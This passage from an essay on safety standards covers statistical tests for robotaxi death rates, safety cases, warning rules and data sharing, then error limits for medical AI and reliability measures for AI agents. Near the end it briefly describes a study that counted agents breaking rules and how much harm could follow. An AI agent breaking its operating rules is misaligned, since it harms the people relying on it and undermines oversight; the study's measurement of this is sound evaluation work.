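A regulator can also release the cars gradually, limiting their number, location or operating conditions and loosening those limits as their record improves. RAND describes precedents in which NHTSA granted temporary exemptions from US vehicle standards to obtain safety data, after the manufacturers had submitted evidence from laboratory and off-road tests. Each exemption covered at most 5,000 vehicles. If 5,000 robotaxis each drove 50,000 miles a year and were twice as deadly as human drivers, they would cause about three additional deaths a year.

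The drawback of starting small is that a good car saves fewer lives at first. In the earlier example, the driving in question kills 8,000 people a year. Suppose the regulator thinks a new car is equally likely to be 30% better than human drivers or 10% worse, which makes it 10% better on average. After a year on the road, the regulator learns which it is and withdraws the car if it is worse.

| First-year policy | Average lives saved over five years | Extra deaths if the car is worse |
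|---|---|---|
| Release for all of this driving | 5,600 | 800 |
| Release for 1% of it, then expand or withdraw | 4,800 | 8 |

Counting only these deaths, full release does better. But 800 extra deaths would probably provoke a much larger backlash than 8. If the larger failure delayed the 90% better version by about three months more than the smaller one would, the two policies would lead to about the same number of deaths. With any longer delay, starting small would save more lives.

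A small initial deployment also has to produce enough evidence. In the example, 1% of the driving is about 7 billion miles a year. Over that distance the cars would cause either 56 or 88 deaths, a difference a regulator could probably detect. Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year, over which human drivers would cause about two deaths. A regulator overseeing a fleet of that size must therefore rely mainly on injuries and near misses.

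Waymo's expansion already looks much like a limited release. Bloomberg estimates that it has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco but only dozens in Denver, where it has yet to prove itself in winter. But its expansions are getting larger. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reports that Waymo added all of that area within a week.

According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023), the city had asked California's utilities commission, before the Cruise crash, to set safety requirements first and then expand the services in steps. The commission allowed unlimited expansion instead. A cap would have lowered the chance of the October crash by limiting the number of cars on the road, but it wouldn't have made Cruise more candid afterwards.

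The main danger of a cap is that it stays in place after the evidence supports raising it. Growing from 0.006% of US driving to 80% takes fewer than 14 doublings. Waymo's rides increased tenfold in 22 months, doubling about every six and a half months. At that pace, which no company is likely to sustain, Waymo would reach 80% in under eight years. Under a cap that allowed one doubling a year, it would take nearly 14. The cap would cause very few deaths this year, when the whole fleet probably prevents about two, but it could eventually delay wide use by six years. The regulator should therefore publish in advance which safety records would lead it to raise or lower the cap.

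## Showing that a system meets the standard, before and after release

Once a regulator has set a required failure rate, the obvious way to check whether a car meets it is to drive the car and count its failures. This works well for injuries, but deaths are so rare that a company can't drive far enough to count them before release, and for the strictest targets it could never drive far enough.

### Counting miles without a failure

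Suppose a car kills people at exactly the highest rate allowed, L. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−Ln), and a more dangerous car's chance is lower still. A regulator who wants confidence C that the true rate is below L therefore needs enough miles to bring this chance down to 1 − C:

e^(−Ln) = 1 − C

n = −ln(1 − C) / L

For 95% confidence, the car must drive about three times as far as a car at the limit would go, on average, between deaths, because −ln(0.05) ≈ 3.

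Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report from 2016, applied this test to the US death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. The answer is 275 million miles without a death. For a required rate five times lower, it is 1.4 billion. If people die during the test, the car can still pass, but it has to drive further:

| Deaths during the test | Miles to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million | Miles to show a rate five times lower |
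|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 1.4 billion |
| 1 | 435 million | 2.2 billion |
| 2 | 578 million | 2.9 billion |
| 5 | 964 million | 4.8 billion |

Passing at 95% confidence means that a car worse than the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean that the car has a 95% chance of being safe enough. The 95% level is a convention, and Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for components. At that level, 64 million miles without a death would be enough to pass.

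In 2016 all of these distances looked out of reach. Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars running day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. At the rate it drove between March and June 2026, when it added 50.7 million miles, Waymo's fleet would cover that distance in about 16 months. Alphabet's chief executive put Waymo's total above 300 million miles in late October, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Tesla claims 10 million for its robotaxis, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that the company didn't make clear whether this includes miles with a human supervisor.

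Waymo has therefore driven about as far as the test requires of a car that never kills anyone. But its cars had been in two fatal crashes by 127 million miles. If each crash counts as one death and there are no more deaths, Waymo would need 578 million miles to show parity. At its present pace, it would reach that distance around the end of 2027.

The same test is easy to complete for injuries. Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, applied it to San Francisco, where human ride-hail drivers had one crash with a meaningful risk of injury every 85,000 miles. Usually only one of the two drivers in a crash is mainly responsible, so the researchers assumed that a human driver causes such a crash every 170,000 miles. To pass, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 510,000 miles without causing one. By February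 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had driven 1.24 million miles in the city and caused between zero and two such crashes. Even if they caused two, the test requires only about 1.07 million miles, so they passed.

The uncertainty about those two crashes is typical. The researchers had to decide from crash reports who was at fault and how dangerous each crash was, and the reports often left out the speed. One car had hit cardboard debris, and nobody could tell whether it would have avoided a person in the same place. The researchers couldn't design a test for deaths because they had no count of deaths caused by the human drivers.

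### Why a small advantage takes billions of miles

Over a billion miles, drivers with the 2013 death rate would kill about 11 people and a car that was 20% safer would kill about 9. Chance alone typically moves the car's count by 3 in either direction, so a billion miles is too few to tell the two apart. More miles help because the expected difference grows in proportion to the miles, while the variation due to chance grows only with their square root. Over 11 billion miles, the expected counts are 120 and 96, and chance typically moves the car's count by only about 10.

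If the car is safer than people by a fraction A, and people have death rate H, the distance is roughly

n = 6.2 × (1 − A) / (A²H)

The factor 6.2 gives 95% confidence and an 80% chance that a car which really is that much safer will pass. Because A is squared, halving a small advantage makes the test about four times as long. The table combines Kalra and Paddock's results for 5% and 20% with others worked out in the same way. (Their formula is unreliable when few deaths occur, so the bottom two rows use exact probabilities.)

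| How much safer the car really is | Miles needed to show that it is safer at all | Years at 200 million miles a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 215 billion | 1,075 |
| 10% | 51 billion | 255 |
| 20% | 11 billion | 55 |
| 50% | 1.8 billion | 9 |
| 80% | 580 million | 3 |

The policy that did best in Kalra and Groves' model, releasing cars at a 10% advantage, thus relies on a difference that no present fleet could confirm in two centuries. A fleet like Waymo's could confirm an 80% advantage, but only after release. Confirming an advantage in reported injuries takes about one-seventieth of the distance, and 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20% advantage.

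These distances are also too short, because calculating them requires assuming that the human death rate is known and fixed. Cars keep getting safer, and Kalra and Paddock point out that the American rate fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. If a company spends nine years showing that its car is 50% safer than human drivers, the human death rate may fall during that time.

A regulator can shorten the test by lowering the bar, for example by requiring evidence only that the car is at most 10% worse than human drivers. A car that is really 20% safer than they are could pass in about 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion. The regulator would then risk approving a car slightly more dangerous than a human driver, which may be reasonable if there are other reasons to think the car is safe.

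Kalra and Paddock wanted to know how anyone could tell, before release, that autonomous cars were safe enough. On a safety engineers' mailing list, Derek Jones called their calculation silly, since 100,000 cars could do in 14 years what 100 cars would do in 400. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Jones was asking a different question, because a fleet of 100,000 cars can show only after release that it was safe enough to release.

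### Targets that no test can reach

Testing can't practically show that a system meets a target as low as aviation's one catastrophe per billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying continuously.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this argument in 1993, and Strigini summarizes it in the same exchange. They asked how much test flights should change an existing opinion about an aircraft. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that its catastrophe rate is one in a billion hours, and believe that it is otherwise one in ten million, a hundred times higher. The aircraft then flies 5,000 hours without a catastrophe. The chance of that was 99.9995% at the lower rate and 99.95% at the higher one, so the engineers' confidence in the lower rate should rise from 90% to 90.004%.

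The flights add almost no confidence, so nearly all of it must come from other sources. Littlewood and Strigini also doubted that the other evidence people offered could support such claims. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached a similar conclusion the same year about testing life-critical software.

If we start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is t/(t + t), or one half. As a rule of thumb, a failure-free record therefore supports a prediction about a period as long as the record itself, but only a poor prediction about a much longer one.

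### Adding what engineers already know

Before an automated car drives on public roads, engineers have reviewed its design, tested its brakes and run its software on recorded traffic. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the results of road driving. The analyst assigns a starting probability to each possible failure rate, based on this knowledge, and revises the probabilities as the car drives. But when there are few failures, the result depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and an analyst who chooses them for mathematical convenience may make the car look safer than the evidence warrants.

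Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, use a more cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers state only how confident they are, θ, that the car meets a design goal ε. The analyst then considers every set of starting probabilities that fits this statement and uses the one least favorable to the car. If nobody dies, that means a probability of θ that the car only just meets the goal and 1 − θ that it is only just worse than the limit L, since a car slightly over the limit is the hardest bad car to expose. The distance needed is

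n = ln[ Cθ′ / ((1 − C)θ) ] / (L − ε), where θ′ = 1 − θ

Their example uses the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as the limit and a rate 100 times lower as the design goal. The results for 10% and 90% in the table are theirs, and the other two come from the same formula.

| Confidence before road testing that the car meets its design goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence in parity |
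|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

With strong prior evidence, the test takes a quarter of the distance that Kalra and Paddock require, and with weak evidence almost twice as much. In the last row, an engineer who claims 95% confidence at the outset doesn't have to do any test driving, so a company's own value for θ deserves suspicion.

For engineers who began at 90%, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, because a death is much more likely to come from the bad car than from the nearly perfect one. The higher figure also depends on the lowest failure rate that anybody thinks possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death per million billion miles. If they had set it a thousand times higher, the requirement would be about 920 million miles. A regulator would probably find it hard to defend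 either number.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that 90% confidence could come from a simple backup system that doesn't use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can check such a system by conventional methods. But the stoppage in Wuhan showed that stopping isn't always safe, and the researchers say that finding strong enough evidence for the safety levels people want remains "an unsolved problem". Their method is most useful for making a company state how much of its confidence comes from driving on the road and how much it had before.

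### Simulated miles

A simulator can put a car through thousands of dangerous encounters without endangering anyone, and repeat them whenever the software changes. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) illustrates the limits of simulation with a company that simulates 10 billion miles, drawing on 100 million miles of recorded traffic, and checks the results with 10 million miles of road testing. The simulation can include only the kinds of event that somebody has recorded or imagined, even though its total mileage looks more than sufficient for Kalra and Paddock's failure-free test.

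If there are 1,000 kinds of strange event, each of which happens once in 100 million miles, each kind has a probability of e^(−1), or 37%, of being absent from the recordings. About 370 kinds will therefore be absent, and together those will happen once every 270,000 miles. If one in a hundred of these encounters kills somebody, the car will cause a death every 27 million miles, more than three times the rate for human drivers in 2025. The company could have simulated a trillion miles from the same recordings without finding this out.

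A realistic simulator therefore provides good evidence that a car handles known situations, but little evidence about how many unknown ones remain. A company can estimate that number by tracking how often its cars still meet new situations. If they met as many in the latest ten million miles as in the ten million before, the list of known situations is far from complete.

### From minor crashes to deaths

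Since injuries are so much more common than deaths, an analyst can try to infer one from the other:

deaths per mile = injury crashes per mile × deaths per injury crash

A fleet's injury rate is easy to measure, but estimates of its deaths per injury crash usually have to rely on data from human drivers. The resulting error may not matter for a very safe fleet. Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so its injury crashes would have to be 5.6 times as likely to kill as theirs for the death rates to be equal.

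Waymo's figures allow a check on this kind of inference, using serious crashes in place of deaths. In its human baseline, 5.6% of injury crashes cause a serious injury or a death. At that rate, 10 of Waymo's roughly 182 injury crashes would have been serious, but three were. Part of the gap is probably because robotaxi companies report minor injuries that people don't. The types of crash also differ. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, compared with about a sixth in the human baseline. Waymo had 15 crashes between vehicles at intersections, while people would have had about 404.

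The borrowed share was wrong by a factor of three, and by chance the error favored Waymo. On faster roads the error could easily go the other way, so an analyst should estimate the share separately for each type of road. The inference also fails for any fault that can cause a severe crash without first causing minor ones. For example, Uber's software lost track of a pedestrian's path each time it reclassified her, and a flaw like that might kill somebody before it caused any minor crashes.

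### The safety case

No single kind of evidence is enough, so companies increasingly combine several kinds in a safety case. A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as that the car is acceptably safe on city streets, and divides it into narrower claims until each is small enough to check. The table shows an invented fragment of a safety case, which would support the claim that a car will not hit a person crossing an unlit street.

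| Claim | Evidence | What would count against it later |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the person at 100 meters | Night tests on a track | Later detections on public roads |
| Software predicts the person's path even when it can't classify them | Simulation and recorded encounters | Predictions that jump as the person crosses |
| The car can stop in the distance available | Brake tests on wet and dry roads | Emergency braking more often than expected |
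| A separate brake acts if the software fails | Tests with the main software switched off | Frequent use of the separate brake |

A reviewer with such a document for Uber's car in Tempe could have asked for the evidence behind its second and fourth lines, and Uber would have had none. The third column is as important as the second. Koopman and Wagner explain that UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, ties the safety case to measurements made on the road, called safety performance indicators. These can show that a claim has failed before anybody is hurt.

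The company that writes a safety case wants it to succeed and can leave out a hazard without noticing. Small doubts also add up. If the argument needs 20 claims and each has an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is 82%. An independent reviewer should therefore look for missing claims as well as weak evidence. Waymo says it judges readiness by its safety case and afterwards checks that judgment against its crash record. This is the right order, but outsiders can examine the crash record much more easily than the safety case.

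### New software and new roads

The mileage tests all assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same, but a fleet's software changes often. If Waymo replaced its software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles, and even a version five times as deadly as human drivers would have a 39% chance of killing nobody in that time. Koopman and Wagner say that no company could afford to repeat full-scale road testing before every update.

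A trend of improvement can't prove that a system meets the standard either. Zhao and colleagues applied several statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's records of human drivers taking over from the software, and found that the models could be useful for planning tests. But they warn that the latest change may break the trend and sharply raise the failure rate, and that a model's predictions won't reflect this until the next failure.

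The failure-free test can also be applied to updates. If 50 in a row have caused no serious trouble, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of such updates are bad. A company that releases one update a month could still have a bad one about every year and a half.

Injuries reveal a bad version much sooner than deaths do. At Waymo's usual rate, its cars have about 11 injury crashes in a month of 17 million miles. An alarm set at 18 crashes a month would go off by chance in about 4% of months, and would catch a version with twice the usual rate 87% of the time. If the company releases each version to a few cars first, collecting this evidence will take longer.

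Moving to a new city weakens past evidence in a similar way. Of the 271.3 million miles in Waymo's published record, only 8.6 million were in the Atlanta area. At the average US death rate, drivers would cause 0.1 deaths over that distance, so the absence of deaths would be almost no evidence of safety. But Waymo's baseline predicts about 56 injury crashes and its cars had about 7, so the injury record already supports the claim that the software works there. A regulator could accept the safety case from an old city, identify which of its claims depend on local roads, weather or police practice, and require new evidence only for those.

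### Releasing a car while doubts remain

Koopman and Wagner point out that a company can remove most of its uncertainty about a self-driving car's safety only by releasing the car, although that uncertainty is a reason not to release it. They propose a "positive trust balance" to address this. The company must show, through sound engineering and as much testing as is practicable, that it has good reason to expect the car to be safer than human drivers, but it does not have to prove this before release. In return, it accepts a stricter duty to monitor the cars after release, investigate every near miss and fix the causes without waiting for crashes to accumulate.

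Near misses are useful evidence because they are much more common than collisions. Suppose a safety case predicts one close, fast pass of a pedestrian per million miles. Ten million miles, which Waymo drives in less than three weeks, should then produce about 10. If the prediction were right, there would be 17 or more less than 3% of the time, so a company that saw that many would learn within weeks that its prediction was probably wrong. The regulator still wouldn't know how many deaths to expect from the extra near misses, since nobody knows how often a robotaxi's near miss turns into a collision.

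California acted on signals of this kind in November 2026. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that the state suspended Waymo's driverless trips on freeways after one car drove into a construction zone and another tried to overtake highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the company reported 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 9, none of which caused a collision or an injury.

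A regulator who counted only crashes would have seen nothing wrong. The published comparison with human drivers wouldn't have shown the fault either, because it covers only surface streets. California suspended the service where the fault was dangerous and left the cars on city streets, where their record is good. But it cited similar incidents going back to May, so a rule agreed in advance might have led to the suspension months earlier.

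The proposal's weak point is that it relies on a company to report its own near misses and stop its own cars. Koopman and Wagner say that it can't work without a strong safety culture, and they warn against releasing a poor car on the promise of fixing it later. Cruise had permits to carry the public when it left out of its report that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. A regulator should therefore grant the lower burden of proof only where it can see the data and halt the service without the company's agreement.

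### A warning rule for deaths

Some faults can be identified without statistics, from a single incident such as a car ignoring a police officer. But even a fleet that meets the standard will cause some deaths, so the regulator has to decide beforehand how many are too many.

Suppose the required rate is 0.24 deaths per 100 million miles, between four and five times lower than the human rate in 2025. In 200 million miles, about a year of Waymo's driving, a fleet exactly at that limit should cause m = 0.48 deaths. The chance of three or more is

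1 − e^(−m)(1 + m + m²/2) = 1.3%

Three deaths within 200 million miles are therefore good evidence that the fleet doesn't meet the standard. The next table shows how often an alarm set at two or three deaths would go off for fleets of different quality.

| True deaths per 100 million miles | Expected in 200 million miles | Chance of 2 or more | Chance of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 (just meets the standard) | 0.48 | 8% | 1.3% |
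| 0.48 | 0.96 | 25% | 7% |
| 1.10 (as deadly as human drivers) | 2.2 | 65% | 38% |
| 2.20 | 4.4 | 93% | 81% |

The alarm set at three deaths seldom goes off without cause, but it would miss a fleet as deadly as human drivers 62% of the time. An alarm set at two deaths would detect more dangerous fleets, but it would also go off more often for safe ones. The regulator could use both, opening an inquiry at two deaths and restricting the fleet at three. Either way, the regulator also needs the injury and near-miss alarms, because a rule based on deaths is too slow to be the main protection.

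The calculation assumes that deaths come one at a time. If three people die in one crash, the regulator should investigate it but count it as a single fatal crash, or it will mistake bad luck for a pattern. The rule also has to specify when counting starts, because anyone who can pick the worst 200 million miles afterwards will find three deaths more often than 1.3% of the time. Robotaxis often drive empty, which lowers their deaths per mile, so deaths of pedestrians and people in other vehicles need a separate limit.

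### After an alarm

Three deaths in 200 million miles give an estimated rate of 1.5 per 100 million miles, with a 95% range of 0.31 to 4.4. The whole range is above the required rate of 0.24, but it includes the human rate of 1.10. The fleet has therefore probably failed to meet the standard, but it may be safer than the drivers it replaced. If it is, taking all its cars off the road would lead to more deaths.

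The regulator should first find out whether the deaths share a cause. If all three followed the same update, the company should return to the previous version that day. If all three happened at unlit crossings, the company should keep its cars away from such crossings at night until engineers have repaired the fault and shown that the repair works. A shared cause justifies quick action even if the statistics are ambiguous, because it will keep killing people as the fleet grows.

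If no common cause appears, a freeze on new cars and new cities is a sensible response. Another year at 200 million miles and a rate of 1.5 would cause less than one extra death compared with human drivers. Meanwhile, independent engineers can examine the near misses. The freeze should end when the record meets a condition that the regulator published before the alarm. It should become a suspension if the evidence shows that the fleet is deadlier than human drivers.

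Rules like these also protect companies. A regulator watching ten such fleets should expect a false alarm about once every eight years, even if every fleet just meets the standard. A good company can survive a freeze and an inquiry, but a ban would give it a strong reason to dispute what counts as a death.

### Who should hold the data

Companies currently hold most of the data, including their mileage. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that David Harkey, the president of IIHS, warned that current data collection isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion. It also reports Koopman's worry that companies' safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases.

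Even Waymo's published record has gaps. Waymo relies on police reports to count serious crashes. It has to request these reports, and it marks a case as unknown if the report hasn't arrived in time, so the published rate could be missing a recent serious crash.

A public agency should hold a copy of the records needed to apply the warning rules. These include every crash and near miss, the miles driven by each software version in each city and on each type of road, and how often remote staff stepped in. The company should also have to preserve the sensor recordings of serious events and hand them over on request. Much of this is commercially sensitive, so the agency could publish the rates and keep the recordings confidential, while letting approved researchers check its work.

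Kalra and Paddock recommended that regulators gather evidence from pilot projects, review it on a fixed schedule and change the requirements accordingly. That would have been difficult in 2016, when there was little driving to review. Automated vehicles have now driven hundreds of millions of miles, which is enough for regular reviews if regulators require companies to share the data.

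## Setting standards for medical AI and AI agents

A required failure rate for medical AI is most naturally set per case, such as one patient's X-ray, rather than per mile as for self-driving cars. For an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps on its own, the natural unit is a task, such as handling a customer's refund. Researchers have often counted doctors' mistakes, so hospitals can compare software with doctors. But nobody has counted the human mistakes in many of the jobs that agents do, and some of agents' worst failures are ones no person could cause.

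### What radiology staff would accept

A hospital in Copenhagen introduced an algorithm that looks for osteoarthritis on knee X-rays, and the algorithm misclassified the first patient. It was sorting patients without immediate supervision, though a specialist read every image later. The team had planned for almost a year and had checked the algorithm against local experts, but the mistake still made them surprisingly skeptical, according to Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*

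At a morning conference in February 2022, radiology staff, including secretaries and administrators, said what error rate they would accept from human readers reporting on knee osteoarthritis and what rate they would accept from AI. The average answers were 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI, so the staff wanted AI to make about 40% fewer mistakes.

The researchers calculated these averages from 44 people, excluding a 45th who would have accepted errors in 30% of cases from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would make the averages 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI, and by a rough calculation the difference would no longer be statistically significant.

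The staff's 6.8% limit on AI errors was also lower than the error rates their colleagues had achieved. In earlier tests against experts, human readers misread about 10% to 14% of knee X-rays and the algorithm misread about 13%. The algorithm would probably meet a standard of parity with human readers, but neither it nor the people it was meant to help would meet the 6.8% limit.

Some of those errors may not be errors at all, since experts themselves disagree about knee X-rays. Suppose the expert's answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong in a fraction r of cases, and the algorithm is independently wrong in a fraction e. Then

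apparent error rate = e(1 − r) + r(1 − e)

If r is 5%, a perfect algorithm will seem to be wrong 5% of the time. To meet a limit of 6.8%, an algorithm could really be wrong in at most 2% of cases. A hospital should therefore find out how often its experts agree with each other before setting a limit.

Many specialists want AI to do more than match human performance. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, which covered ophthalmology, dermatology, radiology and radiation oncology, 64.1% of respondents said that AI for disease screening should outperform the average specialist. For AI that only advises a specialist, the share rose to 80.1%. A higher standard for advisory software makes sense even though a specialist can catch its mistakes, because a second opinion is useful only if it is sometimes right when the specialist is wrong. Software that replaces a doctor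 can be useful even if it is only as good as the doctor.

How much patients care whether a human or AI makes the decision depends on how they are asked. Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from AI, mostly because they thought that people make mistakes and technology shouldn't. Two of them argued, more convincingly, that one radiologist can miss only a few cancers in a day, while a software fault could affect every hospital that uses it. Patients with macular disease, an eye condition, were instead asked to rank whole packages of care. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* found that the error rate and a second check mattered far more to them than whether a human or AI made the decision, and that they hardly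 cared whether the checker was human.

Lenskjold and colleagues conclude that AI doesn't necessarily need a lower error rate than people. They ask whether slightly worse accuracy might be acceptable if the software relieved a shortage of radiologists.

### Missed disease and false alarms

An overall error rate combines two very different mistakes, missed cases and false alarms. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have cancer. The table compares two programs with a worthless one that labels everyone healthy.

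| Program | Missed cancers | False alarms | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declares everybody healthy | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Finds 90% of cancers, clears 95% of healthy people | 10 | 495 | 5% |
| Finds 97% of cancers, clears 85% of healthy people | 3 | 1,485 | 15% |

The worthless program has the lowest overall error rate of the three. A limit of 6.8% would allow it and exclude the program that finds the most cancers. A regulator therefore needs one limit on the share of people with the disease whom a program misses, and another on the share of people without the disease whom it wrongly flags.

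The right standard depends on what happens after an alarm. Switching from the second program to the third finds seven more cancers but causes 990 more false alarms, or about 141 for each extra cancer. If a radiologist spends two minutes taking another look after each false alarm, each extra cancer takes less than five hours of work to find. If each false alarm leads to a biopsy, the third program may do more harm than good.

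Before using the software, staff can misjudge how they will weigh false alarms against missed disease. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* describes a program that prioritized chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service. Beforehand, radiologists and radiographers said they preferred false alarms to missed disease. After using it, they found it too sensitive, and few considered that acceptable. A radiologist would still read every X-ray the software had not flagged, but some staff worried that the radiologist might become complacent and miss disease. Because good software can make its users less careful, a hospital should measure how much disease the software and staff miss together.

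### How far a trial lets AI fall short

No trial can prove that software misses exactly as few cancers as doctors do, because chance always leaves some uncertainty. Medical researchers deal with this through non-inferiority trials. Before the trial they choose a margin, which is the largest shortfall they would accept. The software passes if

upper end of the confidence interval for (AI's miss rate − doctors' miss rate) < margin

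A smaller margin requires a much larger trial. The next table assumes that doctors and software each miss 20% of cancers, that 1% of the people screened have cancer, and that the researchers want an 80% chance that software as good as the doctors will pass, using a 95% confidence interval.

| Margin | Cancers needed in each group | People screened in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 250 | 25,000 |
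| 5 points | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 2.5 points | 4,000 | 400,000 |
| 1 point | 25,000 | 2.5 million |

Researchers are therefore tempted to choose a generous margin. In a country that screened a million people a year under these assumptions, a margin of five percentage points would allow 500 more missed cancers a year. Software that passes the trial is unlikely to be worse than the margin allows, and it may be better than that. The hospital still needs a reason to run the risk, such as shorter waiting times that lead to earlier treatment for other patients.

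A non-inferiority margin works in the opposite direction from a safety factor, because it accepts software that might be slightly worse than the doctors. That can be reasonable, but a hospital can't show that it has met a stricter standard for AI than for humans just by meeting a non-inferiority margin. The whole confidence interval for the difference in performance would have to favor the software by at least the amount the standard requires.

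The margin can also add up. If researchers compare each new version with the previous one and allow five percentage points every time, the miss rate can climb from 20% to 40% over four versions that all pass. They should compare every version with the doctors instead. False alarms also need their own margin, or a developer could pass by making the software flag more scans.

### Errors over many steps

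A program that reads X-rays makes one judgment per image. An agent that books a trip has to understand the request, search for flights, compare prices, fill in forms and pay, and a mistake at any point can ruin the result. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the agent never recovers from a mistake, then

chance of completing the task = p^n

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
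|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To complete 99% of its 100-step tasks, an agent needs a success rate of about 99.99% per step.

An agent that makes errors on 1% of steps completes 37% of its 100-step tasks if it corrects none of them, but 90% if it notices and corrects nine out of ten. People also get through long tasks by correcting their mistakes, so the fair human baseline is the share of whole tasks that they complete properly. But some mistakes can't be corrected, such as paying a stranger or deleting the only copy of a file. Steps that risk such mistakes need a much lower failure rate than the rest, or a person to confirm them.

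The right measure also depends on whether anyone can choose among several attempts. An agent with an 80% success rate has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, but only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times. The higher figure applies to a programmer who can test five versions of some code and keep one that works, while the lower applies to an airline that needs all five customers handled correctly.

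### How long a task an agent can be trusted with

METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, measures how success falls as tasks get longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length, measured in the time a human expert needs, at which METR predicts a given success rate. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, the horizon is at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate but only about 3 hours at 80%.

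Both figures come from one curve. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR runs a model about eight times on each task and fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and the 80% horizon is 3 hours, β is about 0.83. The lower rows of this table extend the curve to success rates that employers might demand.

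| Success rate demanded | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 90% | 68 minutes |
| 95% | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 14 seconds |

These rows are only an illustration, since METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a small change in the curve would greatly change the bottom rows. But the general pattern matters for setting a standard, because a model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a programmer two days may be dependable only for very short jobs.

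The curve also shows that errors don't simply compound with task length. If the model had the same chance of going wrong in every hour of work, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. The actual 80% horizon is 3 hours, which suggests that the model fails some short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length.

A time horizon doesn't provide a human baseline, because it is based on how long people take to do a task, not how often they fail at it. METR's tasks are also all software tasks, so a company that wants an agent to handle refunds has to test it on refunds.

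An agent with a low success rate can still be useful if somebody checks its work. Suppose a person can check the result of a 16-hour task in one hour and redo the work if it is wrong. With an agent that succeeds half the time, the person spends an average of 9 hours per task instead of 16. But if the person overlooks one bad result in ten, 5% of the finished work will be wrong. Without any check, half of it will be wrong. The required success rate should therefore rise with the agent's independence.

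### Twelve measures of an agent

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the same recommendation. They judge an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest to be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. Their study, which first appeared in February 2026 and now covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, uses the word "reliability" for the *nature* of failures and "accuracy" for how often they happen. It divides reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures between them:

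- consistency, or whether the agent gets the same result in a similar way and at a similar cost when it repeats a task
- robustness, or whether it copes with broken tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its success
- safety, or how often it breaks rules and how much harm could follow

The researchers used 165 questions from GAIA, a test that involves web browsing and handling files, and 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 that contained errors. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and made tools fail at random. Afterwards they asked each agent how confident it was, and used another AI model to check for broken rules.

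To measure consistency of results, they calculated the share p of successful runs for each task and averaged (2p − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. An agent that succeeds on four of its five runs of every task has the same 80% accuracy but scores only 0.36. A company can avoid giving the first agent tasks it can't do, but can't predict which runs the second agent will fail.

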